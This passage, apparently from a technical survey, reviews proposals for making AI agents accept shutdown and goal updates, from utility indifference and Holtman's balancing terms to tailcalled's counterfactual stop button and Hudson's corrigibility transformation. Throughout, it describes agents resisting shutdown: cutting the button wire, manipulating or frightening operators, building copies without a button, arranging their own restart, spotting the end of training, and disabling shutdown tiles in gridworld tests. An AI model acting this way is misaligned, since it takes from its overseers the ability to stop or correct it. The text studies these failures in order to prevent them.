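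Soares and colleagues would rather use this approach than penalize deception and manipulation. A penalty leaves the agent with a reason to search for ways of influencing people that fall outside the penalty's definition, and they think programmers should not run such a search even if they expect it to fail. They compare adding a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

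### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues prove that, before the button is pressed or left alone, an agent with the correction term acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it. This explains both why the method works and how it fails.

An agent that expects no press gains nothing from a working button. Suppose it can cut the button's wire and use the copper to raise the value of its task from 10 to 10.1, and that U_S deducts 1,000 if the agent is still running after a press. The correction is then 10.1 − (−1,000) = 1,010.1, and the agent's total after a press is −1,000 + 1,010.1 = 10.1. The correction cancels the whole deduction, so the agent cuts the wire to gain 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that any gain in U_N, however small, outweighs any loss in U_S, however large. An agent writing software for heavy machinery would therefore not spend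 even a moment making the machinery obey shutdown commands.

The same reasoning applies to side effects on the operator. The agent will use noisy equipment that speeds up the task slightly, even if the noise stops the operator from hearing an alarm. If sending a persuasive message doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent is indifferent between sending it and staying silent. The correction removes the reward for changing the operator's decision, but it gives the agent no reason to protect that decision. Path-specific objectives don't give it one either.

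Soares and colleagues also found a way for the agent to exploit the correction. Suppose the agent gets 10 utility if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent receives that amount as compensation when the button is pressed, so it gets 10 either way and therefore builds the arm. More generally, such an agent will take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they turn out badly, which violates the third requirement. It will also remove any mechanism that would shut it down after good news.

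The arm works because f *conditions* on the button being unpressed, and an unpressed button is evidence of heads. Both actions would be worth 5 under an intervention that kept the button unpressed without changing the coin. Soares and colleagues thought such counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the neglected button, because the refund that causes the neglect is central to the method. U_S is also hard to write. If someone presses the button while an agent is halfway through constructing a building, it is unclear whether the agent should stop immediately or first make the site safe.

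### Holtman's balancing terms

The engineering difficulties are easier to see when the agent takes more than two actions. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulates an AI that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars in each. Its reward is 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. The AI can build one fewer car in a step and use the time to lobby people to press the button later or earlier.

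Without a correction, the AI lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect. If one act of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never came. Holtman then tried seven different rewards for electric cars after the press. The AI delayed the press when the reward was 1.5 or less and hastened it when the reward was 2.5 or more. It left the people alone only at 2, where electric cars earn as much after the press as petrol cars did before. This is the problem of choosing r again, but if people wait until the press to choose the number, the AI also has a reason to lobby them about that choice.

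Holtman's solution, which also builds on Armstrong's work, has the AI calculate a balancing term when the button is pressed:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

Here x is the state of the world at that moment, V_N(x) is what the AI could expect from then on under the old reward, and V_S(x) is what it can expect under the new one. Without discounting, the 19 remaining steps would bring 380 from petrol cars under the old reward and 190 from electric cars under the new one, so the AI receives the difference, 190, as compensation. With this term, the AI did not lobby at any of the strengths Holtman tested in this world.

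The calculation starts from the state at the press, so it does not need to condition on the absence of a press. This matters in the factory because the AI can predict the press with certainty, and an expectation conditional on an impossible event is undefined. The change also helps with the coin problem. Holtman gave the AI a gamble between 20 cars and none, and the option to build an arm that would press the button after a loss. Under a version of the 2015 correction, the AI gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, but under the new term it gambled only if the chance was at least 50%. It still built the arm when it gambled, since the arm was free.

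Holtman's AI also protects its own reward function better than Soares and colleagues' agent protects the button. In their model the utility function is outside the world and nothing can alter it, whereas Holtman puts it inside the world, where the AI can lose it. The AI then has a reason to prevent changes that would make it act differently. This protection is limited, however. In one simulation the AI deleted its own balancing term in return for six extra petrol cars. When altering the reward function carried a penalty of 10,000, it took 5,006 extra cars to make the AI do this.

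Other kinds of neglect remain. If pressing or disabling the button happens to raise car production by 1%, the AI does one or the other. Holtman proposes making tampering harder, for example by having the AI run only while a remote centre keeps sending it signed messages, so that people can stop it by no longer sending them. The AI also lets its electric-car equipment break down, because it plans as though it will build petrol cars forever. Holtman therefore adds a large penalty for any state from which the AI could not achieve some minimum under the new reward. This resembles an impact measure, since it depends on how well the AI could pursue a goal it is not yet pursuing. It also shares a weakness with those measures. The penalty can stop the AI from building an unstoppable assembly line for petrol cars, but not an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the new reward counts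 finished cars.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method from a single button to any number of changes. People can upload a new reward function at any time, and each upload triggers a new balancing term. Holtman proves that the AI always takes an action that would be optimal if its current reward function never changed. This can look foolish, as in one run where the AI stopped production to install new petrol-car equipment one step before an upload it could foresee, and never used the equipment. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that keeps awarding a subsidy until the day the policy changes. The blindness leaves decisions about changing the reward function or the policy to other people.

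Another simulation shows how much the AI's behaviour depends on what would happen if it ignored an upload. In this simulation, people would attack the petrol-car equipment if the AI ignored an upload and kept building petrol cars. The real AI never does this, but its compensation equals what an AI that did would earn, and the attack reduces that amount. The real AI therefore loses something from the upload, and at some intermediate levels of lobbying power it lobbied for a delay. At higher levels it didn't lobby, apparently because an AI that ignored the upload could hold off the attack with little loss.

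### Learning from interruptions

Holtman's AI starts with a correct model of its world, but an agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers want it to fetch boxes.

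Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. If I(h) says whether to interrupt after history h, the robot takes action a with probability

θI(h)π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θI(h))π(a | h),

where π is its own policy, π_INT is the policy that the interruption imposes, and θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect. Early in training θ must stay below 1, so that the robot can still explore, but it approaches 1 later. The robot is safely interruptible if π nevertheless approaches the policy that would be best without any further interruptions.

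Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on the learning rule. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the reward plus the discounted value of the *best* next action. An interruption changes what the robot does next but not which next action is best, so it doesn't bias the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action the robot *actually* takes, so its estimates include the reward lost to interruptions. In a two-state example, one policy is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. Staying where nobody interrupts is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay there. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it sample the next action from the robot's own policy during an interruption. They also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

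Two robots with the same history-based reward and the same experience can therefore differ in whether they learn to avoid the operator. Q-learning is safe here because it estimates what the robot would earn if it acted as well as possible without interruption, which is a policy-conditional outcome.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, including the PPO algorithm used in SafeLife, are not safely interruptible in their standard form. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that methods which search directly for the policy with the highest total reward learn to get around interruptions if doing so increases that reward. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, because an agent that ignores every change to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors. Safe interruptibility also does not cover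 a shutdown planned for two o'clock every night, for which the agent should finish or secure its work in advance.

### Three states and a correction

All of these methods adjust the payment or the learning rule to the environment. In 2021, Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, asked what happens if the reward cannot adjust. In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, posted under the pseudonym TurnTrout, he takes up Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that accepting shutdown without seeking it is at odds with having a consistent utility function. Consistency here means satisfying the von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) axioms.

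The example has three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at B. After ten steps, it gets a reward that depends only on where it ends up. If it disables the correction mechanism in the first step, it can go anywhere. Otherwise, people correct it and it has to go to A. TurnTrout calls the agent weakly corrigible if at least one optimal policy leaves the mechanism alone, and strictly corrigible if every optimal policy does.

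Suppose first that the reward depends only on the place. An agent that disables the mechanism can still go to A, so accepting correction is never strictly better. It is equally good only if no place has a higher reward than A. If the three rewards are all different, A has the highest in a third of the ways of assigning them to places, and that share shrinks as the number of places grows.

People want to be able to send the agent to any of the three places, since they may change their minds about which is best. For the agent to be weakly corrigible whichever place they choose, each must be at least as good as the other two. The three rewards must then be equal, so the agent has no preference about anything.

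The reward can instead depend on both where the agent is and whether people have corrected it. Suppose every final state after a correction earns 1 and every other final state earns 0. In the original environment, the agent then accepts correction, whichever place people choose. But in a second environment, people are content and will correct the agent only if it manipulates them into doing so. Manipulating them earns 1 and leaving them alone earns 0, so the same reward leads the agent to manipulate them. No fixed ranking of final-state lotteries that satisfies the axioms makes the agent strictly prefer the desired behaviour in both environments.

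This result is about rewards for final states, and commenters on the post questioned how general it is. One wanted a stronger title, arguing that a constant reward is never interesting, but TurnTrout replied that the proof covered only this small environment. Another objected that the result fails for rewards on whole trajectories, which can penalise disabling the mechanism. TurnTrout gave such a reward, called it a hacky prohibition that rules out the bad action directly, and acknowledged that manipulating people could still tie for the highest reward. The objection seems right. The example supports Byrnes's view that final states are too narrow an input, but it does not show that histories are too narrow as well.

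A third commenter applied Holtman's balancing term to the three places. The agent then expects the same reward whether it is corrected or left alone, and a low reward for disabling the mechanism deters it from doing so. Here too, manipulation scored no worse than honesty. The commenter added a case in which a person is about to change their mind anyway, and the agent can make the change happen sooner and erase all memory of its involvement. The end results are the same, so a score based on them cannot favour leaving the person alone.

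TurnTrout later called the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because training does not produce optimal policies and a reward is a signal that updates a network rather than a goal the network adopts. That criticism applies to every argument in this section that assumes an optimal agent. It applies less to Orseau and Armstrong's results on learning rules, although those results also describe the limit of unlimited training.

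### Measuring what a human could still change

In a follow-up, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, TurnTrout replaced the yes-or-no definition with a quantity. The model is a game between a human and an AI in which the actions of each can change the other's policy. The AI's corrigibility by time n is

max I(π_human; π_AI,n),

where π_human is the human's policy at the start and π_AI,n is the AI's policy at time n. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one of the two reveals about the other, and the maximum is over probability distributions on the policies the human could have. If the human can reliably direct the AI to A, B or C, the measure is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If only two of these are possible it is 1 bit, and if the AI disables the correction mechanism it is 0.

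In the stop-button example, a stopped agent counts as one whose policy is to do nothing. If the agent complies, the operator's choice determines whether it stops or carries on, so the measure is 1 bit. If the agent interferes in any of the three ways, the result is the same whatever the operator originally wanted, so the measure is 0. The 20% chance of a press doesn't affect the measure, which depends on what the operator could choose, not on how likely each choice is. The measure is a policy-level objective, because an agent that would have stopped and one with a cut wire get different scores even if nobody presses the button and both finish the task.

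The measure does not depend on whether the human's influence has the intended effect. An agent that stops when the operator wants it to continue, and continues when the operator wants it to stop, also scores 1 bit. TurnTrout presented the measure as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as something to train an AI on. In a comment, tailcalled welcomed it as similar in approach to the proposal to reward a causal connection between what people want and what happens, but thought several problems remained open.

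## Scoring a policy with the button pressed and unpressed

tailcalled's own proposal, in *Stop button*, is a score that a designer could train an agent on. The designer evaluates each policy in two imagined worlds. In one, a person tries to press the button whatever the agent does. In the other, nobody ever tries. A policy earns credit for stopping in the first world and for doing the task in the second.

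### The formula

The utility function is

U = B_s + V_f.

B is 1 if the button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards (say, within a minute), and 0 otherwise. V is the utility function the agent had before anyone thought about the button, and it may be unsafe. For any quantity X, X_s is its value if a person tries to press the button, and X_f is its value if nobody tries.

Computing the two terms takes a causal model, which tailcalled compares to a computer program that simulates the world. The model must have a separate variable W for whether a person wants to press the button. To find B_s, the designer sets W to "yes", runs the simulation under the policy, and keeps resetting W to "yes" whenever events in the simulation would change it. V_f comes from a second simulation that holds W at "no". In causal notation, the expected score is

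E[B | do(W = yes)] + E[V | do(W = no)].

The stipulation covers only whether a person wants to press the button. Someone who wants to press it still has to reach it, and will fail if the agent has locked the door.

tailcalled suggested building the model from two linked networks, one that predicts physical events and one that predicts what people do. The designer could then swap in a second network whose people want to press the button, or one whose people never do. The substitutes would have to behave much as real people behave, or the agent might learn to give way only to some odd kind of press. Holtman, who devised the balancing terms, commented that the description was too loose to implement even in a toy world. tailcalled replied with a gridworld version. The agent models the person as someone who pursues a reward but often moves at random, and the designer changes that reward to favour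 or discourage pressing.

The sum is a policy-level objective, because no single run can show both what happens if someone tries to press the button and what happens if nobody does. Suppose an agent runs a factory on Monday and nobody tries to press the button. The agent never stops, so B is 0, but B_s is 1 if it would have stopped for anyone who tried.

### The four policies again

In the stop-button example, let a policy's score be the value of the task when nobody tries to press the button, minus any value lost to interference, plus w if the agent stops when the operator tries to press it. tailcalled's formula has w = 1.

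| Policy | Nobody tries to press | The operator tries to press | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | finishes, 10 | stops, w | **10 + w** |
| Cut the wire | finishes, 9 | keeps running, 0 | 9 |
| Talk the operator out of pressing | finishes, 9 | stops, w | 9 + w |
| Provoke a press | finishes, 9 | stops, w | 9 + w |

Persuasion and provocation achieve nothing in either simulation, because the simulation keeps resetting the operator's wish, but they still lower the agent's score. Complying is therefore the best policy for any w of at least 0 and any positive penalty for interference. The designer doesn't need to know the 20% chance of a press, because it doesn't appear in the calculation. The reward for stopping, by contrast, had to lie between 5 and 11.25.

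The agent also has no reason to press the button itself. If it did, it would lose the 10 in the world where nobody else tries to press the button, and gain nothing in the world where the operator presses it anyway.

If interference takes no time or resources, persuading or provoking the operator scores the same as complying. The agent will also flatter the operator if doing so happens to help with the task, as it would under utility indifference.

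The size of w matters when disabling the button raises the value of the task. Suppose the copper from the wire again raises that value from 10 to 10.1. Cutting the wire then scores 10.1 and complying scores 10 + w, so any w above 0.1 keeps the wire intact. The correction term in utility indifference could not keep the wire intact in this case.

The designer needs a larger w if the agent can mistake something else for a press. Suppose the two worlds have equal weight, and one apparent press in ten comes from the world where nobody tries, perhaps because of a faulty camera. With the whole task still to do, stopping at an apparent press gains w nine times in ten and loses 10 the rest of the time, so the agent stops only if w is above about 1.1. For a task worth 1,000, w would have to exceed 111. A commenter raised this problem, noting that an agent with much to lose has a reason to disable anything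 that could stop it before it is sure. tailcalled agreed that the designer would have to balance the two utilities against how bad each kind of error would be.

### Fixing the button or fixing the wish

Jessica Taylor had described a similar design in 2016, in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Taylor's version fixes the button itself. With a tiny probability ε an invisible mechanism holds the button up, and with the same probability it pushes the button down. The agent earns utility only in those two cases. Its objective is roughly

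ε(q E[U_a | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) E[U_b | do(pressed)]),

where U_a is the utility function for normal operation, U_b is the one for shutdown, and q sets their relative weight. Pushing or guarding the button has no effect in the cases that count, so the agent has no reason to do either.

One of the two faults Taylor found in this design arises when people try to press the button and the mechanism holds it up. They will then try to stop the agent some other way, perhaps with bombs, which would reduce U_a. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent their resistance, for example by manipulating them. tailcalled's version largely avoids this by fixing whether people want to press the button. In the world that counts towards V, nobody wants to press it, so presumably nobody tries to stop the agent by other means.

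The agent also makes bad bets. It acts as though the button's position were unrelated to what people want, so someone with ordinary beliefs can win money from it. tailcalled's agent has the same weakness. In tailcalled's example, somebody offers the agent $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable if nobody shuts it down. The agent may well accept, because it acts as though its conduct had no effect on whether people will want to stop it.

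The same objection came up in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 post that divides the agent into two parts. One part assumes the button will stay unpressed, the other assumes somebody will press it, and each can veto the agent's actions. The reply was that an agent that accepts correction will probably be inefficient in some ways. That reply is reasonable when the inefficiency is lost money, but less so when it is a bet that rewards the agent for being dangerous.

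### Side effects the author concedes

tailcalled lists several unwanted effects of the score. The agent has a reason to monitor people closely. Someone who wants to press the button might trip on the way, and the agent would then lose the credit for stopping. It can avoid this by watching for signs that people want to press and pressing the button for them once it is sure. tailcalled did not think this terrible, but would have preferred an agent less obsessed with the button.

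The agent also has a reason to keep people alive, because dead people cannot press the button. In the worst case, it might keep them alive in terrible conditions.

The threat of shutdown doesn't motivate the agent to please anyone. An ordinary agent might behave well so that people leave it running, but this one acts as though nothing it does affects their wish to stop it. Designers who want it to please people have to write that into V. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identify a related gap in Taylor's approach, which gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly. Their own definition of an agent under human control has three parts:

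- The agent shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- It ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse.
- Shutting it down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility.

They write the first part as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means the agent has shut down. Because the request is an intervention, an agent that cuts its wire and then persuades everyone never to press the button fails this test, although it never disobeys an actual request. B_s tests nearly the same thing, but tailcalled's formula has no counterpart to the second part.

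It is also unclear whose wish to press the button should count. Read literally, "no human tries to press" requires all of humanity to consent to the agent's running. The designer could instead count only one named person, or whoever is nearby, but there may be nobody nearby. The score also doesn't depend on how the wish arose. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, hostile aliens alter people's brains so that they want to press the button, and the agent presses it for them with no loss of score.

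### Monday and Tuesday

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, made the main objections in the comments. In the first, he imagined an agent on two days. On Monday its task is going badly and shutdown starts to look more rewarding. The agent considers frightening people into pressing the button, but refrains because only a stipulated wish counts. On Tuesday it is building something that will kill everyone, and people want to stop it. It locks the doors around the button, reasoning that its own conduct, not an intervention, caused their wish. Soares could not see how one score would discourage both the scare on Monday and the locked doors on Tuesday.

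tailcalled answered that the agent cannot sense an intervention directly and has only people's behaviour to go on. The training simulations include whatever the agent does to provoke opposition, and at some point the designer stipulates that people want to stop it. If the agent has locked the doors by then, it loses the credit for stopping, so training discourages locks even when people have good reason to object. And where people already want to press, stipulating that they do changes nothing.

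This answers the objection as long as the agent can't tell the two kinds of wish apart. But a policy that could recognise the wishes it had caused, and locked the doors only against those, would lose nothing under the formula.

Soares then described how an agent might find out which world it was in by frightening people and seeing whether they reached for the button. If they didn't, it would know that the designer was preventing them. *Stop button* had created this problem by suggesting that some simulations start with an ordinary model of people and switch to a stipulated one partway through. tailcalled said this was a mistake in the post. The simulation should start with people who don't want to press, and any later change should not depend on the agent's conduct.

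The correction led to another difficulty, which Soares illustrated with a coin toss that sets people's wishes at the start and a second toss, at an unknown time, that resets them and decides which utility function counts. If the second toss has a half-life of a year, it has almost certainly not happened within the first few days. A press then is weak evidence of how the toss will come out, so the agent resists shutdown. tailcalled responded by redefining the two worlds. The first now covers every sequence of wishes in which someone tries to press at some point, and the second covers only the case where nobody ever does. An attempt to press therefore establishes that the first world applies, and the agent has no reason to resist it.

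The agent still benefits from finding out early whether people want to press the button. tailcalled thought the agent's best method would be to keep the button within easy reach, because people who want to press it will do so, while frightened people might hide their intentions. But tailcalled acknowledged that some manipulation could speed this up, such as pretending that the button was about to become inaccessible.

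By the end, Soares had restated the idea as an agent that is certain its behaviour does not affect whether people want to shut it down. Such an agent sees no benefit in deceiving people about its purposes. Soares could not quickly find a flaw in this version and thought the proposal had the core of a good idea, but was little more hopeful of a satisfying solution. The participants partly agreed about what the agent would have to believe, but still disagreed about whether training could make it believe that.

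### Copies without a button

Soares also pointed out that the agent could disconnect its button, or build a copy of itself without one, and then satisfy both halves of the score. tailcalled rejected the claim about disconnecting the button. B requires this agent to shut down, so disconnecting the button lowers B_s. Doing so adds little to V_f, where nobody tries to press the button and only accidents could set it off.

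tailcalled accepted the part about the copy and called it the main flaw in the proposal. Suppose a copy raises the value of the task from 10 to 12 and costs 1 to build. The agent then scores 11 + w, more than the 10 + w for working alone. Connecting the copy to the stop button at a further cost of 0.1 would lower the score to 10.9 + w, so the agent leaves it unconnected. If the operator presses the button, the agent stops and the copy carries on. In another of tailcalled's scenarios, the agent stops on request and its drones go on to kill everyone, yet both terms of the score stay high. tailcalled later noticed that an agent could also arrange to restart after shutting down, which would satisfy B and leave it free to pursue V.

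tailcalled regarded this as a job for an impact measure, and tentatively suggested

U = B_s + V_f − I_p,

where I_p is the agent's impact if the button goes down. Measures of that kind have their own trouble with subagents, as Armstrong showed. Carey and Everitt's S covers the agent and any subagents, so using it in place of B would close the gap on paper, but somebody would still have to define a subagent. The two-part agent in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* takes a different approach. The part that expects a press can veto any copy that would pursue only the task, although it does nothing to protect the button.

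### Wishes that never react

Soares's most persistent objection was about training. In the simulations, nothing the agent does affects whether people want to stop it, but in the real world its actions do affect this. An intelligent agent would notice the difference, conclude that it had left training, and find that its utility function depends on a stipulation that no longer applies. It might then prevent people from shutting it down while it waited for the stipulation to apply again.

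tailcalled replied that training gives the agent no reason to learn that its conduct influences people's wishes, and that a neural network can learn an exception to its general understanding of people. Soares thought this underestimated how skills generalise. Natural selection never directly favoured the invention of condoms, but it favoured problem-solving and the enjoyment of sex, and people put the two together. An agent that learns how causes work in order to make paperclips could likewise apply that knowledge to its operators.

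This objection applies to agents that learn from the score. A planner that computed both terms from a correct model and followed the best policy would behave as shown in the table, regardless of what it knew about people.

tailcalled admitted to having underestimated the problem and wrote *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* about it. The post replaces the two fixed worlds with averages over many ways of wanting or not wanting to stop the agent:

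U = E_{s∼S}[B_s] + E_{f∼F}[V_f],

where S and F are probability distributions over those ways. tailcalled still thought the stop button could work, because an agent that shuts down at the first attempt sees very little evidence that people react to it. That defence seems optimistic for an agent that has worked alongside people for months before anyone reaches for the button, since it will have seen them react in many smaller ways.

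Tailcalled accepted the objection for anything that needs continuing feedback. The example is an AI that plans food for a meetup. In each training run, the designer secretly picks a dish, the simulated people ask for it at random moments, and the AI earns a reward if they get it. The AI learns to treat what people say as evidence of the secret dish. Real people, however, object just after the AI suggests something they dislike. Once the AI works out that its suggestions cause the objections, it stops treating them as evidence of a secret dish, so it has no reason to heed them.

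Training does little to prevent this. Suppose a simulated remark happens to follow a suggestion one time in ten. Five such coincidences in a row occur about once in 100,000 tries, so an AI that stops listening after five loses almost nothing in training. But a real group could raise five objections within a day, and the AI would then stop listening to them.

tailcalled considered scoring the AI on its worst case, but expected the worst cases to be extreme and unhelpful. Making the simulated people more realistic would mean letting the AI influence when they speak, which brings back the incentive to manipulate them. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* ends without a fix that scales, though tailcalled still expected scores based on counterfactual human wishes to be a necessary part of any solution.

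## Rewarding an action by its value if updates were refused

tailcalled's agent has to act as though its conduct never affects whether people want to stop it, although it does. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent a real option in place of that false assumption. Whenever people ask the agent to shut down or change its goal, it can refuse at no cost. The designer then rewards each action with what the agent could expect to earn if it refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

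Hudson counts shutdown as a kind of goal update, because a stopped agent behaves like one whose only goal is to stop. The method covers only updates that arrive through designated channels, such as a particular button or a code phrase. The agent is still free to resist a stranger who tries to reprogram it, because an agent that accepted updates from anywhere would be easy to hijack.

### Building the reward

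Let Q(s, a) be the expected total discounted reward under the agent's original goal if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The designer first gives the agent a reward of Q(s, a) as soon as it chooses a, and sets the discount factor to 0 so that the agent ignores all later rewards. Such an agent is called myopic, but it still behaves as though it cared about the future, because Q includes the future rewards it expects under its original goal. It also resists shutdown, because actions that prevent shutdown have a higher Q.

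Next, the agent is given the option to refuse updates, so each action a has two versions. Choosing a₀ means doing a and refusing any update, while choosing a₁ means doing a and accepting. If refusing doesn't reduce its reward, the agent has no reason to give up reward to cut a wire, but it will refuse every update that interferes with its goal.

The designer therefore pays Q(s, a₀) for both versions, which makes the agent indifferent between refusing and accepting. A bonus δ, which can be any positive number, breaks the tie:

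R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1[accept],

where 1[accept] is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₀. The agent earns the bonus by choosing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. If an update might help with the original goal, for example by making the agent more capable, the designer can replace Q(s, a₀) with the larger of Q(s, a₀) and Q(s, a₁).

Suppose the button in the stop-button example now sends a request that the agent can refuse. The task is still worth 10, and interference still subtracts 1.

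| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New reward, refuse | New reward, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire and the operator alone | **10** | 8 | 10 | **10 + δ** |
| Cut the wire | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Talk the operator out of pressing | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Provoke a press | 9 | −1 | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by leaving everything alone and refusing to stop. If it could not refuse, it would interfere, as before, because interfering is worth 9 and leaving everything alone is worth 8. Under the new reward, it does best by leaving everything alone and accepting. This holds for any positive bonus and any positive loss from interfering, and it does not depend on the 20% chance of a press.

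Hudson's reward also avoids the coin problem in Soares and colleagues' correction term, where the agent built an arm to press its own button after tails. Its forecast for building the arm assumes that the agent refuses to update when the arm presses the button. The coin is still fair, so the forecast is 5 with or without the arm, and the arm is a bad choice if building it reduces the agent's reward at all.

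### Why the agent must really be able to refuse

In the blog post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson explains that an imagined refusal would not be enough, because nobody can check a forecast about an option the agent never has. It doesn't help to ask the agent to assume that it is still running after someone has pressed a button that always works. That leaves only bizarre possibilities, such as the agent living in a simulation, and forecasts based on them vary wildly. Hudson has a similar worry about Elliott Thornley's proposal that agents compare only histories of the same length. A button that only requests shutdown avoids the problem, because the agent can refuse and the designer can see what happens.

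Training therefore has to include some actual refusals. Hudson conjectures that they can become increasingly rare, and suggests deciding each one by a separate random draw, so that people can get an important update through by repeating the request. If the agent refuses 5% of requests, the chance that it refuses three in a row is 1 in 8,000. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so ordinary experience also improves the forecasts.

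The forecasts come from an extra output of the agent's neural network, and this output has access to the same information as the part that chooses actions. Hudson also proposes having two forecasters compete, so that neither gains by steering the agent towards actions with predictable results.

The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that alters its forecasts or goal takes effect too late to increase that reward. Hudson proves that this removes the agent's incentive to rewrite its goal. This holds even if training has given the agent a slightly wrong goal, as long as that goal agrees with the intended one whenever the agent's goal stays the same.

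### Hudson's theorems

A goal is basic, in Hudson's terms, if its reward does not depend on which goal the agent has. An agent with a basic goal may want to keep it as a means to something else, but not for its own sake. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions in every state would stay the same if designated updates had no effect, whether in some states or all, so no action is best because it avoids an update.

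Hudson proves that the new reward is corrigible whenever the original goal is basic. This holds because the reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused an update, and a refused update already has no effect. Making updates ineffective therefore doesn't change the calculation.

According to the same theorem, until the first update request, an agent with the new reward can perform as well on the original goal as one that pursues that goal directly. This requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whichever goal the agent has. The condition fails if people can tell agents' goals apart and treat the agents differently, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more with an agent that accepts updates. The theorem compares agents that act optimally, so it does not account for the extra training that the forecasts require.

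### Overrides and results

The ICML 2026 version of Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* adds a stronger property, interruptibility. A goal is interruptible if it is corrigible and its best actions don't depend on what happens when people override an action partway through. Hudson proves that the new reward is interruptible, and that every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist if the set of actions is rich enough. Roughly, the set is rich enough if each action has an alternative that would become equally good if overrides had different results.

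Hudson uses "consequentialist" in a third sense, different from Byrnes's and tailcalled's. A goal is consequentialist in this sense if the value of an action depends on the state that actually follows it, either directly or through later rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or take a tunnel, which is worth 9. On either route there is a 20% chance that staff will stop it halfway. If a stopped robot earns nothing, the bridge is worth 8 on average and the tunnel 7.2. Now suppose staff tow any robot they stop in the tunnel to its destination, so that it still earns 9. The tunnel is then worth 9, and the robot takes it. A robot rewarded for results therefore chooses its route partly by what staff do after stopping it. Hudson's reward is 10 + δ for the bridge and 9 + δ for the tunnel, given before the robot sets off, so towing doesn't affect the robot's choice.

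If an agent's choices must not depend on what happens after an override, its reward cannot depend on the actual results of its actions. A reward that still reflects the original goal must then come from a forecast. Hudson's forecast describes what would happen if the agent refused updates, which a well-trained agent almost never does.

The theorem still allows some history-based rewards. A designer could write the forecasts into such a reward, as with Soares and colleagues' correction term, but only for one known environment. A rule that gives a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for anything else is also non-consequentialist and needs no forecast, but the designer must know in advance which actions count as complying.

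### Tests in gridworlds

Hudson compared the method with four other designs. One was a standard learning agent. Two received an extra reward for accepting updates, small in one design and large in the other. The last could not refuse updates.

In the first gridworld, which extends the shutdown test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a goal. On the way it crosses a designated shutdown tile and an undesignated one, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Each tile has its own button that disables it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the undesignated tile.

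Hudson trained each design 64 times. Agents with the new reward accepted shutdown in 89% of tests when both tiles were working and in 92% when only the designated tile was working. Since the tile sends a request only 90% of the time, they accepted nearly every request. Agents with the other designs accepted shutdown in at most 10% of tests. The standard agents usually refused, while agents that could not refuse usually disabled the designated tile first. When the designated tile was off, agents with the new reward always reached the goal.

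The comparison with the large reward is less informative. Those agents could earn 128 for accepting shutdown, four times as much as for reaching the goal, yet they refused in at least 75% of tests. They evidently had not learned to maximise their reward, so their failure may be due to insufficient training. A fully trained agent with this reward would step back onto the tile until it shut down, whereas an agent trained with Hudson's method would have no reason to.

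The second gridworld tests a change of goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is under supervision, and picking it usually triggers a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted the agent to ignore the supervision when choosing fruit and to accept any request to switch.

| Design | Accepted the update, much fruit | Accepted the update, little fruit |
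|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 5% | 5% |
| Cannot refuse | 30% | 65% |
| Large reward for accepting | 96% | 74% |
| Hudson's method | 98% | 95% |

The agents that could not refuse updates mostly avoided the supervised fruit instead. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised pieces per run, compared with 7.8 for the standard agents. They also picked about a third fewer pieces of ripe fruit, so removing the ability to refuse made them worse at their task without ending their resistance.

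### A test with language models

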